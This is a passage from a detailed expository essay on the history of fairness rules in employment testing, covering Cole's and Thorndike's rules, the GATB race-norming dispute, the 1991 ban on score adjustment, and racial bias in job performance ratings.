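Petersen and Novick concluded that equality between groups was the wrong goal. They recommended that an institution state how much it values each of the four outcomes of a selection and choose the applicants with the highest expected value. An institution can value an outcome differently for different groups if it has a reason to.

The method reduces to a threshold. Let B be the benefit of selecting someone who would succeed instead of rejecting them, and C the cost of selecting someone who would fail instead of rejecting them. If an applicant's chance of success is p, selecting them adds p × B – (1 – p) × C to the expected value. That amount is positive when

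p > C / (B + C)

If B and C are the same for every group, this is Einhorn and Bass's single risk threshold. An employer that requires a 70% chance of success acts as if the loss from a bad hire is 2.3 times the gain from a good one.

Suppose a good hire from the majority is worth 1 and any bad hire is worth −2. The threshold for the majority is then 67%. If the institution values a good hire from the minority at 2, the threshold for the minority is 50%. In Case B, the institution would select about 16% of the minority and 23% of the majority with these thresholds, which is close to the result of Cole's rule.

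Each rule also implies how much a good hire from one group is worth relative to a good hire from the other. If an employer in Case B has exactly 100 places and cares only about the number of good hires, following Thorndike's rule amounts to valuing a good minority hire about 1.3 times as much as a good majority hire. The figure is about 1.4 for Cole's rule and 1.5 for demographic parity.

#### Darlington's bonus

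Darlington's k is a more direct expression of a value. It is the amount of predicted performance an institution would give up to select a minority applicant, so it is in effect an explicit bonus for group membership. Darlington wanted to replace the idea of "cultural fairness" with "cultural optimality", a policy decision about how to balance accuracy against cultural factors.

Setting k fixes how much performance the institution will give up for each minority applicant, but not how many it will select. A bonus of half a standard deviation equalises selection rates in Case B. In Cole's example where the groups perform equally well despite a gap in test scores, the same bonus gives selection rates of 46% for the minority and 13.6% for the majority, while separate regression lines with no bonus would give 20% for each group.

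Cole objected that this approach favours a group in advance and may lead an institution to neglect performance. Yet in her example where the minority's regression line is flatter and lower, her rule selects more minority applicants than the half-point bonus does. Her rule also gives up some performance, without requiring anyone to specify how much.

#### Whose values?

Assigning a value to each outcome does not settle the dispute over the rules, because people can disagree about the values too. Bond says employers, minority groups and the public would have to agree on how to weigh, for instance, the wish for more minority doctors, police officers and teachers against the harm of accepting people who fail. He calls such agreement "a big 'if'".

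If the employer alone chooses the values, it may give every group the same ones and so use a single risk threshold, with the consequences that Cole objected to. In the earlier example of two equally able groups, that threshold selected 18% of the better-predicted group and 5% of the other. Cole thought capable applicants had a right to equal chances of selection. Someone who agrees will not accept that a higher total value for the institution makes up for violating that right.

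The approach does make the disagreement easier to see. Thorndike acknowledged in 1974 that judgments about fair use depend heavily on a person's values. Robert Linn wrote in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models" and that researchers needed to deal with them explicitly. If an employer has to state that it values a good minority hire at 1.4 times a good majority hire, it must defend that number. Under Cole's rule, it can defend an attractive principle without calculating the number. American employers have had little opportunity to act on such numbers since 1991, because the law forbids them to use different cutoffs by race.

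### Three ethical positions

John Hunter and Frank Schmidt, psychologists who studied employment testing, tried in 1976 to identify the values behind the definitions. They described three incompatible ethical positions:

- **Unqualified individualism:** the employer should select the people with the best predicted performance, using any information that improves the prediction, including group membership.
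- **Qualified individualism:** the employer should select on predicted performance but never use group membership, even if it would improve the prediction.
- **Quotas:** each group should have a fair share of the places, however people define that share.

The two kinds of individualism disagree only when the groups have different regression lines, as in Cole's example, where the groups perform equally well despite different test scores.

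| Position | Minority selected when groups perform equally | Minority selected in Case B |
|---|---|---|
| **Unqualified individualism** | 20% | 4.5% |
| **Qualified individualism** | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| **Quota based on successes (Thorndike)** | 20% | 13.3% |
| **Quota based on applicants** | 20% | 20% |

Using group membership can therefore help a minority greatly or not at all, depending on whether the test underpredicts the minority's performance. In the left-hand column, the unqualified individualist reaches the same result as a supporter of quotas, but for a different reason.

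Einhorn and Bass's procedure is a form of unqualified individualism. Cleary's standard is compatible with both qualified and unqualified individualism when a test meets it, but only an unqualified individualist can use separate regression lines to correct a biased test. Demographic parity is a quota based on each group's share of applicants, while Thorndike's rule is a quota based on each group's share of the applicants who would succeed. Conditional statistical parity can fit different positions, depending on which factors count as legitimate. If no factors do, the rule is a quota, but if the test score is the only one, a single cutoff satisfies both the rule and qualified individualism.

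Cole's rule is harder to place because its justification is individualist but it works like a quota in practice. The justification is based on the rights of people who could do the job. An employer can't identify those people in advance, so it has to set different cutoffs to equalise their average chance of selection across groups.

American law also mixes the positions. Camilli (2006), in *Test fairness*, notes that Title VII was meant to protect individuals but relies on evidence about groups. Statistics may show discrimination against a group without showing that the employer discriminated against any particular member. Camilli also describes a view of fairness that goes beyond fair competition. On this view, unqualified individualism "lacks the moral impetus for promoting social change".

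### Do the definitions need a causal explanation?

Hunter and Schmidt argued that no statistical definition of fair selection could succeed without an analysis of what causes the differences between groups. For example, they criticized Darlington's condition of equal scores at equal performance, which treats performance as a cause of test scores. They objected that the available measure of performance usually comes after the test, as college grades do, and so can't have caused a student's score on the entrance exam.

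A gap in scores between equally good performers from different groups can violate the condition even when nothing is wrong with the test. Suppose a test measures ability perfectly, two groups differ by one standard deviation in ability, and performance correlates .5 with ability because luck and circumstances also affect it. Among people who perform equally well, members of the lower-scoring group will still score 0.75 standard deviations lower on average, because they are more likely to have reached that level of performance with the help of luck.

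A test whose questions put one group at a disadvantage could produce the same gap. The sensible remedy then would be to replace the questions, but that would accomplish nothing in the example of the perfect test. The psychologist Anne Anastasi made a similar point in 1961, writing that no test score can "reveal the origin of the behavior it reflects". Hardt and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2016 with their two imaginary credit scores.

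Hunter and Schmidt's argument is persuasive against using a formula to diagnose what is wrong with a test, but less so against using one to distribute places. Causal analysis can rule out mistaken remedies, but people who agree on the causes can still disagree about who should get the jobs. If everyone agreed that poor schools had lowered both a group's test scores and its job performance, an individualist could still want to hire on predicted performance, while someone who favours quotas could see the poor schools as a reason for compensation. Cole's argument does not depend on the cause, since a capable applicant has the same complaint whatever made the test a poor guide to their ability.

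### The argument returns in machine learning

Like Petersen and Novick, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* against requiring decisions to satisfy a formula for equality between groups. Their term "classification parity" covers Cole's rule, demographic parity, equal precision and any other rule that equalises a rate calculated from the four outcomes.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's main objection is that these rates depend on people far from the cutoff, a problem called infra-marginality. With a single cutoff in Case B, capable majority applicants have a 37% chance of selection and capable minority applicants have a 10% chance, even though the employer treats applicants with the same estimated chance of success alike. The rates differ because more of the capable majority applicants score far above the cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel regard such gaps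 as an expected result of accurate estimates when groups differ in risk. Removing the gaps often means treating some low-risk members of one group as high-risk and some high-risk members of another as low-risk.

They also reject a ban on using group membership. When a man and a woman have similar criminal records, the woman is usually less likely to turn violent later, so a risk score that ignores sex can overestimate the danger she poses. For this reason, some places, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women and men. Hunter and Schmidt call this use of group membership unqualified individualism.

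Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone. If the estimates are less accurate than they could be, a single threshold can hide discrimination. For example, a bank could base its risk scores only on an applicant's neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If white and minority residents of the same neighbourhood defaulted at similar rates, the scores would be correct on average for both groups. The bank could still use them to refuse loans to creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

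The recommendation is close to Petersen and Novick's method with the same values for every group. Like Petersen and Novick, Corbett-Davies and Goel allow exceptions. A lender might use different standards to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and a college might do so because a diverse student body benefits all its students. Corbett-Davies and Goel would weigh these wider effects directly instead of equalising error rates.

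Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that parity rules can harm the groups they are meant to protect. This is most plausible in lending, because a loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower as well as the bank. In hiring, it depends on how much failing at the job harms the applicant. Moving from a single cutoff to Cole's rule in Case B gives 12 more minority applicants a job, and about seven of them succeed. The group as a whole is worse off only if failing harms a person considerably more than succeeding benefits them. The change also harms the majority applicants who lose those places, while the employer ends up with only one or two fewer successful hires.

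### Why the 1970s debate faded

By 1989, Cole had stopped looking for a single rule. That year, as executive vice president of the Educational Testing Service, she told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that no single number or method could establish whether a use of a test was fair. In her paper for the Commission, she argued that fairness was part of validity, by which she meant whether the evidence supports the particular conclusion someone draws from a score. She did not return to her conditional probability rule in that paper.

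Cole's paper gives the example of right-handed students who score higher than left-handed ones. Before concluding that the right-handed students had learned more, she would want to compare the two groups' school grades and check whether the left-handed students had taken the test at desks built for right-handers. Judging whether the test was fair would also require considering the content of its questions, its scoring and its purpose. Cole thought that lower average SAT scores among black students could be evidence that they were less well prepared for college, if other evidence supported that conclusion, but the scores could not show how those students would have done with the same earlier opportunities as white students.

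This approach would reveal problems that Cole's 1973 equation could not, such as the unsuitable desks. But the equation was meant to show where an employer should set the cutoff on an imperfect test, and broad professional judgment doesn't determine that, even after the employer has gathered all this evidence.

In 2001, Cole called the results of fairness research "ultimately disappointing", because it had produced no generally accepted way to decide whether a test was fair. She added that testing specialists and the public often disagreed. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute the end of the debate largely to the number of competing definitions, which left it largely unclear when to prefer one over another. Some researchers in the 1970s also came to think that the formulas obscured the real problem of finding a rational basis for compensating disadvantaged people.

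Many testing specialists turned to examining individual test questions for bias instead. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman proposed that a question is unbiased if people of the same ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. Test publishers could use this idea, now called differential item functioning, without agreeing on how to distribute jobs or college places. By the time of Cole's paper, the Educational Testing Service was using it to screen questions for the SAT.

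The method can identify an unusual question, but it can't show whether the test as a whole is biased or what cutoff an employer should use. Researchers usually have no independent measure of ability, so they compare people with the same total score. If every question puts a group at the same disadvantage, the total score does too, and the comparison won't reveal it. Bond therefore notes that such methods assume the test as a whole is valid for every group.

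## The General Aptitude Test Battery dispute and the 1991 ban on score adjustment

In 1981, as academic interest in formal definitions of fairness was fading, the U.S. Employment Service began encouraging state employment offices to rank job seekers by how their scores on the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) compared with those of others in the same racial or ethnic group. About 30 states were using the system in 1991, some of them in only one office, according to a government notice from that year reprinted in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Bulletin 99-20* (1999). Congress outlawed adjusting scores by race in November 1991.

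Before 1981, the offices had used separate versions of the battery for some 450 occupations, with pass marks that excluded only people whose abilities resembled those of the weakest third of workers. The Service then concluded that the GATB predicted performance in nearly every occupation, so offices could rank all applicants and refer the highest scorers to employers. Ranking predicts performance better than a low pass mark, but it excludes many more members of a lower-scoring group. *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (Gottfredson, 1994) puts the average GATB score of black applicants about one standard deviation below that of white applicants, and the Hispanic average about half a standard deviation below. The Service feared that the resulting adverse impact would deter employers from using the test.

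### How within-group scoring worked

The Service's answer was within-group scoring, which critics called race-norming. An office carried it out in four steps:

1. It combined each applicant's results on the cognitive, perceptual and coordination tests into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs.
2. It looked up each score in a conversion table for the applicant's group (black, Hispanic or "other", which mostly meant white and Asian) and read off a percentile within that group.
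3. It merged everyone into a single list, ordered by percentile, and referred people from the top.
4. It gave employers the percentiles without stating anyone's group.

In one job family, a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a percentile of 70, so they ranked equally. A white applicant with 320 ranked below both. Gottfredson reports that in another job family, a raw score of 300 converted to a percentile of 79 for a black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else.

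If the applicants in each group resemble the people whose scores were used to build the conversion table, the same share of every group will score above any given percentile, so within-group scoring produces demographic parity. In practice the resemblance was rough, because the tables came from workers in earlier validity studies and pooled different jobs. The National Academies applied the tables to workers in 72 jobs, with a cutoff that accepted half of the nonminority workers in each job. The median acceptance rate for minority workers was 55%.

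The offices did not tell applicants about the separate tables. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991) describes a handout in Virginia that explained that a score of 50 meant "you scored higher than 49 percent of the people nationwide". On some parts of the test, a black applicant at the 50th percentile among black applicants would have been at the 16th percentile among whites. The National Academies committee that reviewed the system called this practice deceptive.

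In 1986 the Justice Department threatened to sue over the scoring. William Bradford Reynolds, who headed its civil rights division, argued that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids classifying people by race even to help a disadvantaged group. The National Academies contrasted his view with that of Burke Marshall, who had held the same post in the 1960s and distinguished between racial classifications meant to exclude people and those meant to include them. The Justice and Labor Departments agreed that the Employment Service would stop extending the system until the National Academies committee had reported.

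### Why the committee supported adjustment

The committee's 1989 report (cited as Hartigan and Wigdor) found that the GATB had an average validity of about .3 and was not biased against black workers by Cleary's standard. It still recommended adjusting scores, because a weak test rejects a larger share of the successful people in the lower-scoring group. In the earlier example with that validity, a single cutoff selected 27% of the successful people in the higher-scoring group and 6% of those in the lower-scoring group.

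The committee attributed such gaps to low scores, not to race itself. It still judged that fair use of a test requires at least that the test's inadequacies not fall more heavily on groups "already burdened by the effects of past and present discrimination".

Richard Seymour of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law used GATB data for 47 jobs to show that ranking by score would have screened out a much larger share of the successful black workers than of the successful white ones. It would also have let through a larger share of the poorly rated white workers than of the poorly rated black ones. He concluded that tests "systematically under-predict black job performance" and could be justified only as an affirmative-action programme for whites.

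The committee accepted the pattern Seymour described but rejected the conclusion that the GATB underpredicted Black workers' performance. Black workers on average performed slightly worse than white workers with the same score, so the test slightly overpredicted their performance. Seymour had instead compared the scores of workers who performed equally well. Both patterns can occur in the same data, as they did among the carpenters.

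The Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy* reports that Seymour also argued that white pupils more often attend schools that give standardised tests and so are more familiar with them. If unfamiliarity lowered black applicants' scores without affecting their work, they should do better on the job than their scores predict. The GATB data do not show this, although bias in supervisors' ratings could have hidden it.

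### Four referral rules compared

The committee compared four ways to decide whom to refer:

- **Raw score:** refer people in order of their unadjusted scores.
- **Within-group:** refer people in order of their percentile within their own group.
- **Performance-based:** add the (1 – r²)m points that equalise the groups' scores at each level of job performance.
- **Minimum competency:** set a low cutoff and refer people at random from everyone above it.

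In the first scenario, the test has a validity of .20 in both groups, and the same regression line fits both. Minority applicants make up 30% of the pool and score 0.9 standard deviations lower on average, with the same spread. The .20 figure comes from the 72 studies that included at least 50 black and 50 nonminority workers and is uncorrected, unlike the committee's overall estimate of .30.

The second scenario is less favourable to adjustment. Validity is .20 for the majority and .15 for the minority, and a minority worker who scores at the majority mean performs 0.20 standard deviations worse than a majority worker with the same score. The minority's scores also vary less. In both scenarios, the office refers 20% of the majority.

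| Rule | Correlation with performance, first scenario | Minority referred, first scenario | Correlation with performance, second scenario | Minority referred, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw score** | .22 | 4% | .23 | 3% |
| **Within-group** | .20 | 20% | .18 | 18% |
| **Performance-based** | .20 | 19% | .19 | 16% |

The correlations are for both groups combined. With raw scores, the correlation exceeds .20 because the groups' average scores and average performance differ in the same direction. Within-group scoring removes the difference in average scores and so loses the information it gave about performance.

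In the first scenario, adjusting scores reduces the employer's gain from using the test by about a tenth. If an employer hires the top fifth of all applicants, the hires' expected performance is about 0.31 standard deviations above the applicants' average with raw scores and 0.28 with within-group scores. The adjustment also raises the minority's referral rate fivefold.

In the second scenario, within-group scoring reduces the employer's gain by about a fifth, and expected performance falls from 0.32 to 0.25. The loss is larger than in the first scenario because within-group scoring ignores a larger difference in the groups' average performance, about 0.35 standard deviations compared with 0.18. The loss also grows with selectivity, and an employer that hires one applicant in 20 would lose about 0.10 standard deviations of expected performance per hire.

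The committee was reluctant to rely heavily on the second scenario because the samples were small and the ratings might be biased. It concluded that the adverse impact of raw scores was "out of all proportion" to the gains in performance. This conclusion is persuasive for an employer that hires one applicant in three, but less so for one that hires one in 20 under the second scenario.

Minimum competency predicted performance poorly and left a wide gap in referrals. In the first scenario, its correlation with performance was .13 with one cutoff and .09 with another. If half of the majority clears the cutoff, only about 18% of the minority does, so choosing at random among those who pass would give minority applicants 37% of the majority's chance of referral.

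The committee also rejected an attempt to shrink the gap by choosing different questions. Under a settlement with the Golden Rule Insurance Company, the developers of Illinois's tests for insurance agents had to prefer questions on which black and white candidates' success rates differed by no more than about 15 percentage points. Over three years, this reduced the overall gap only modestly. Most questions with small gaps are very easy or very hard, and the settlement also discouraged very hard ones.

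### What the committee recommended

The committee recommended continuing to adjust scores. It slightly preferred within-group scoring, because that method was simpler than performance-based scoring. But it noted that performance-based adjustments might be easier to defend in court, since they shrink as a test improves.

The committee also suggested a compromise, the Combined Rules Referral Plan, under which an office would refer everyone who qualified by either raw score or within-group percentile. In the committee's example, an employer with two openings asks to see four people. The raw ranking selects three white applicants and one black applicant, while the within-group ranking selects one white applicant and three black ones. Two people are on both lists, so the employer sees six. No one loses a referral, but the employer still has only two jobs to fill and must make the choice that the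 office avoided.

Employers would also receive each applicant's percentile within their own group and their chance of being a better-than-average worker. The National Academies' *Central Recommendations* gives the example of a black applicant at the 50th percentile of the black group, who has a 40% chance, and a white applicant at the 50th percentile of the "other" group, who has a 50% chance. The second number shows how little a difference in test scores reveals about job performance.

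### The case against adjustment

Gottfredson, who had campaigned against race-norming, argued that the committee had presented a political preference as a scientific finding. For each black or Hispanic applicant an office refers because of an adjustment, it passes over a white or Asian applicant with a higher score. The committee had calculated the loss to employers but not to those applicants. This omission is serious in an analysis of fairness, because the white applicant with 320 points in the earlier example had no more control over the test's weakness than the black applicant with 283.

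She also objected that the remedy didn't match the harm. The committee had attributed the false rejections to low scores, not race, but the adjustment went to every black and Hispanic applicant and to nobody else. Because offices referred people from the top of the list, it mostly helped the higher scorers in those groups. Black applicants also received about twice as large an adjustment as Hispanic applicants, because their group's average was lower. A defender can answer that when places are few, many capable people just below the cutoff are also falsely rejected. But this does not explain why a white applicant with the same raw score should get no help.

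To show the effect on performance, Gottfredson reworked the committee's figures for the carpenters. She estimated that giving good black carpenters the same chance of passing as good white ones would raise the number of good black carpenters who passed from eight to 14, and the number of poor ones from five to 17. The change would add two false acceptances for every false rejection it avoided. She wrote that "being Black would now be strongly associated with being a poor worker", because more than half of the black carpenters who passed would be poor at the job, compared with 13% of the white ones.

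This reply is fair because the committee chose the example, but the carpenters are an extreme case. Their success rates of 78% and 36% correspond to a performance gap of about 1.1 standard deviations, three times the gap in the committee's less favourable scenario. Suppose instead that the validity is .3, the score gap is one standard deviation, success means reaching the majority's average performance, and the employer selects the top 20% of majority applicants. The performance-based adjustment then adds slightly less than one false acceptance for each additional capable worker. About 56% of the selected minority applicants would succeed, compared with 67% of the selected majority applicants.

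Gottfredson also thought the committee had understated the test's validity, partly by not correcting for the narrower range of scores among people already hired. A higher validity would shrink the performance-based adjustment but not the within-group one, so this criticism counts more against the performance-based method, which the committee slightly preferred.

The Employment Service had accepted some loss of productivity from the start. It reasoned that many employers would balance their workforces by race anyway, and that within-group scoring was the way to do this that least reduced the test's predictive accuracy. That argument depends on what employers would have done without within-group scoring.

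### Does testing reduce minority hiring?

Both sides assumed that an unadjusted test would reduce minority hiring. Autor and Scarborough (2004), in *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, checked this at an American retailer whose 1,363 shops replaced informal screening with a computerised test in 1999 and 2000. Managers still interviewed applicants, but the company strongly discouraged them from hiring anyone in the lowest quarter of scores. The shops switched at different times, so Autor and Scarborough used records of 33,924 hires to compare shops that had adopted the test with those that had not yet done so.

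Black applicants averaged 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants on the test, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 below. The researchers used how long workers stayed as a measure of productivity, and workers hired with the test stayed 10% to 12% longer. The gain was about 23 days for both black and white workers. The racial mix of hires hardly changed.

Autor and Scarborough explain that a test reduces minority hiring if it gives employers a worse impression of a group than they already had. If interviews already reflect the average difference between groups, an equally unbiased test mainly helps the employer choose better within each group. They simulated six combinations of biased and unbiased tests and interviews, and only the one with an unbiased test and unbiased interviews fitted the results.

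The finding can't settle the GATB dispute. The retailer used a personality test with small score gaps between black and white applicants, and its managers could weigh the scores against other information. If it had hired on scores alone, taking the top 9% of white applicants and using the same cutoff for black applicants, the impact ratio would have been about 0.70. With the GATB's gap of 0.9 standard deviations, the ratio would have been about 0.14. The researchers also had no count of applicants by race from before the retailer introduced the test, so they had to assume that the racial mix of applicants stayed the same.

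But the study exposes a weakness in the committee's comparison, which showed how each rule would treat minority applicants but not how employers already treated them. An employer that drops a test still has to choose people another way, and interviews may exclude just as many minority applicants.

### The 1991 ban

In 1990 the Labor Department proposed to suspend the GATB for about two years while it improved the test. Many of the 1,523 respondents who commented opposed the proposal. Meanwhile, by Gottfredson's account, EEOC staff used the committee's reasoning to press several large companies to adjust their scores, and the committee's definition of fairness entered the legislative history of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed. The bill's sponsors were already denying that their next bill would impose quotas, so they agreed to add a ban on score adjustment.

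Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers and referral agencies to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) explains that neither a legitimate business reason nor a valid affirmative-action plan creates an exception.

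The Labor Department ordered offices to stop within-group scoring immediately but let states keep using the GATB, preferably as one factor among several. It also planned new research on the test, which about 600,000 applicants took each year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*. A later National Academies review, *Developing New Norms*, doubted that small changes to the GATB would be enough and urged research into alternatives with higher validity and less adverse impact.

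U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-166* (1991) banned score adjustment and also confirmed disparate-impact lawsuits, which was one of its stated purposes. An employer must therefore justify a test that excludes too many members of a group, but may not reduce the exclusion by changing that group's scores.

### What remains of Thorndike's and Cole's rules

When used for hiring, Thorndike's and Cole's rules usually require a different cutoff for each group, so US employers can't apply them to tests in their original form. The ban covers the committee's two adjustments and seemingly its combined plan, which also relies on scores adjusted by race. Einhorn and Bass's procedure is also unlawful when it sets cutoffs by race, even if it raises the minority's cutoff, because the ban isn't limited to adjustments that help minorities.

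The ban leaves employers free to change a test for everyone, for example by lowering the common cutoff. Suppose the test has a validity of .3 and the gap between the groups is one standard deviation. With a cutoff that passes 20% of the majority, minority applicants who would succeed on the job are about a fifth as likely to pass as majority applicants who would succeed. With a cutoff that passes 80% of the majority, they are about two-thirds as likely. But if the employer then picks at random from those who pass, it loses about three-quarters of the test's benefit in choosing among majority applicants, and would need other useful information to make up the loss.

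In the early 1990s, testing specialists turned to banding, which treats scores as equal if the difference between them could easily be due to measurement error. On the Wonderlic, a common test of mental ability, a band at the usual 95% level is 0.96 standard deviations wide, almost the same as the average gap between black and white test-takers. Choosing at random within a band does not use race, but according to Gottfredson, banding removes most of the adverse impact only if minority applicants get preference within the band.

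Gottfredson recommended adding measures of qualities that are less cognitive, such as personality. For some jobs, these can both improve prediction and reduce adverse impact, though she expected little effect in the most intellectually demanding occupations.

Employers can still use the two rules as audit measures, because calculating a ratio does not change anyone's score. An employer can test its current staff, compare their scores with their job performance, and find out whether its cutoff would reject good workers from one group more often. It can then look for a better test. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that revising a process to remove unnecessary barriers is not discrimination, because the employer is not preferring one group over another in decisions about individuals.

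An audit is safer, however, while the employer is still designing a test than after people have taken it and are waiting for their results. The National Association of Scholars' *The Score* points out that the Supreme Court drew on the 1991 ban in *Ricci*, when it ruled against New Haven for discarding its exam results.

The same limits could apply to hiring algorithms. If a model's score counts as the result of an employment-related test, an employer may not use the group-specific cutoffs that Hardt and colleagues proposed, although it can still calculate their fairness measures. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* raises a harder case, in which a model weighs the same facts differently for white and nonwhite candidates. The model uses no separate cutoffs and doesn't adjust finished scores, but race still affects the result.

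The 1991 ban on adjusting scores remains in force, but federal agencies are retreating from disparate impact, the other half of the 1991 compromise. Banks, Charles and Overton (2026) argue that AI may reinforce racial inequality in ways that current legal doctrine is poorly equipped to handle.

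## Can job performance serve as the yardstick?

An employer that audits its test by Thorndike's or Cole's rule needs to know which people would do the job well, but it usually has only supervisors' ratings of the people it hired. Errors in those ratings affect every measure that conditions on performance, some much more than others.

### When supervisors mark down good workers

Suppose half the people in each of two groups are good at the job, but supervisors rate a fifth of the minority's good workers as poor. The recorded success rates are 50% for the majority and 40% for the minority, so Thorndike's rule accepts an impact ratio of 0.8 when it should require 1. An employer that selects 50% of the majority and 40% of the minority follows the rule and just meets the four-fifths threshold, although the minority gets a fifth fewer places than its true performance justifies.

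Cole's measure can remain accurate despite the same bias. If the supervisors' mistakes are unrelated to test scores, the good workers who keep their good ratings are a representative sample of all the good workers. Suppose each group has 100 people, 50 of them good workers, and the test passes 30 of the good majority workers and 20 of the good minority workers, so the true rates are 60% and 40%. The minority rate an auditor finds depends on which ten good minority workers lost their good ratings.

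| Good minority workers marked down | Left with good ratings | Of these, passed the test | Apparent chance for the successful | Ratio to the majority's 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 50 | 20 | 40% | 0.67 |
| **4 who passed and 6 who failed** | 40 | 16 | 40% | 0.67 |
| **10 who failed** | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.83 |
| **10 who passed** | 40 | 10 | 25% | 0.42 |

The third row is the most worrying. If a test and a supervisor both penalise people for the same irrelevant thing, such as a dialect, the workers the supervisor marks down will mostly have low test scores. They drop out of the comparison, so the audit understates the disparity. If prejudiced supervisors in the earlier imaginary case had marked down eight capable black carpenters who failed the test, good black carpenters' true chance of passing would be 8 in 24 (33%), not 50%.

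Biased ratings affect other standards more. Good workers whom supervisors mark down are counted as "poor", which distorts the second half of equalised odds even when the mistakes are unrelated to scores. Equal prediction is also affected. If 80% of the people who pass in each group are good workers, but only 64% of the minority members who pass are rated good, the test will seem to overpredict minority performance. Biased ratings can therefore produce the same pattern that the studies of overprediction found.

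Even without prejudice, errors in supervisors' ratings can make a test that satisfies equalised odds appear to violate it. Suppose 78% of one group and 36% of another are good workers, and the test passes 80% of good workers and 30% of poor ones in both groups. If supervisors misjudge a random 15% of good workers and 15% of poor ones, people with good ratings will have a 78% chance of passing in the first group and a 68% chance in the second. The gap arises because more of the people with good ratings in the second group are actually poor workers, most of whom fail the test.

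### Ratings compared with other measures

If prejudice strongly affected ratings, the racial gap should be larger in ratings than in counts of output, errors or absences. *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (McKay and McDaniel, 2006) combined 572 results covering about 110,000 workers. On average, White workers did better than Black workers by 0.28 standard deviations on supervisors' ratings and by 0.22 on objective measures. Without the GATB studies, where the gap in ratings was 0.40, both gaps were 0.21.

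The kind of performance measured mattered more than whether a supervisor judged it. The right-hand column below shows how much the kind of performance would matter under Thorndike's rule if applicants differed as these workers did and success meant reaching the white average.

| Measure of performance | Black–white gap | Thorndike's target impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| **Absence and lost time** | 0.09 | 0.93 |
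| **All objective measures** | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| **All supervisors' ratings** | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| **Work samples** | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| **Job knowledge tests** | 0.53 | 0.60 |

An employer could move the target from 0.93 to 0.60 by changing what it counts as performance, even if none of the measurements is biased. Work samples and knowledge tests are also tests, so they may share any faults of the selection test.

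Earlier reviews disagreed about how gaps on objective measures compare with gaps on ratings. Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman (1986), in *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance*, found nearly equal gaps, 0.21 on objective measures and 0.20 on ratings. A 2002 review by Chung-Yan and Cronshaw, which McKay and McDaniel summarise, put the gap at 0.12 on objective measures and 0.30 on ratings. Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), in *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance*, compared measures of the same aspect of performance and found that gaps on objective measures were similar to those on ratings or somewhat larger. For quantity of work, the gaps were 0.32 on objective measures and 0.09 on ratings, but the objective figure came from only three samples with 774 people.

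These reviews make it unlikely that prejudice accounts for most of the average gap in ratings, but they can't rule out a smaller bias. Ratings contain more random error than objective measures, which makes a gap look smaller in standard deviations. After correcting for this, McKay and McDaniel's figures without the GATB studies are 0.33 for ratings and 0.27 for objective measures. An objective measure can also be unfair. McKay and McDaniel included studies in which black and white police officers worked in areas with different crime rates, which could affect an officer's record even if the arrests were counted accurately.

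Ratings also seem to depend on the rater's race. *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) found that white raters favoured white workers by 0.37 standard deviations and black raters favoured black workers by 0.45. The effect was more likely where black workers were a small share of the workforce. Only 14 studies had black raters, while 74 had white raters, and the two groups of raters may have judged different workers. *The existence and nature of racial bias in supervisory ratings* (Stauffer and Buckley, 2005) re-examined the research and called it a mistake to believe that ratings are free of racial bias.

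There is evidence on the other side too. Mracek's East Carolina University thesis, *Locus of Rater-Ratee Race Effects as Influenced by Rating Source*, compared ratings with hands-on tests in which workers demonstrated their tasks. Supervisors from the majority did not underrate minority workers and, if anything, overrated them. Kraiger and Ford (1990), in *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, pooled 25 studies and found that ratings followed measured work performance more closely for black workers than for white ones.

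#### Teachers

Schools offer a better check, because many teachers have both a rating from a classroom visit and a record of how much their pupils learned. Grissom and Bartanen (2021), in *Potential Race and Gender Biases in High-Stakes Teacher Observations*, used about 460,000 yearly records from Tennessee. They split the gap in ratings into two parts:

gap in ratings = gap in true effectiveness + gap due to bias

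White teachers' ratings were 0.15 standard deviations higher than black teachers', and women's were 0.30 higher than men's. Both gaps persisted among teachers whose pupils had made similar progress in test scores and attendance. If those measures fully captured effectiveness, bias would be the likely explanation, but they capture only part of it. Grissom and Bartanen calculated that, to explain the gaps, any unmeasured aspect of good teaching would have to be much more closely related to race or sex than the measured aspects are.

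Their definition of bias includes circumstances as well as prejudice. Within the same school, black teachers tended to have more low-achieving pupils, and teachers of such pupils got lower ratings. Teachers also got somewhat higher ratings from evaluators of their own race. The racial gap in ratings disappeared or reversed in schools where most teachers were black.

In Chicago, the typical black teacher ranked at the 37th percentile of ratings and the typical white teacher at the 55th, according to the UNC School of Education. Steinberg and Sartain (2020) found that differences in pupils' progress explained none of that gap. Differences between schools explained 89% of it, as Education Week (2020) reported, and differences between classrooms explained the rest. Unlike in Tennessee, the evaluator's race made no difference.

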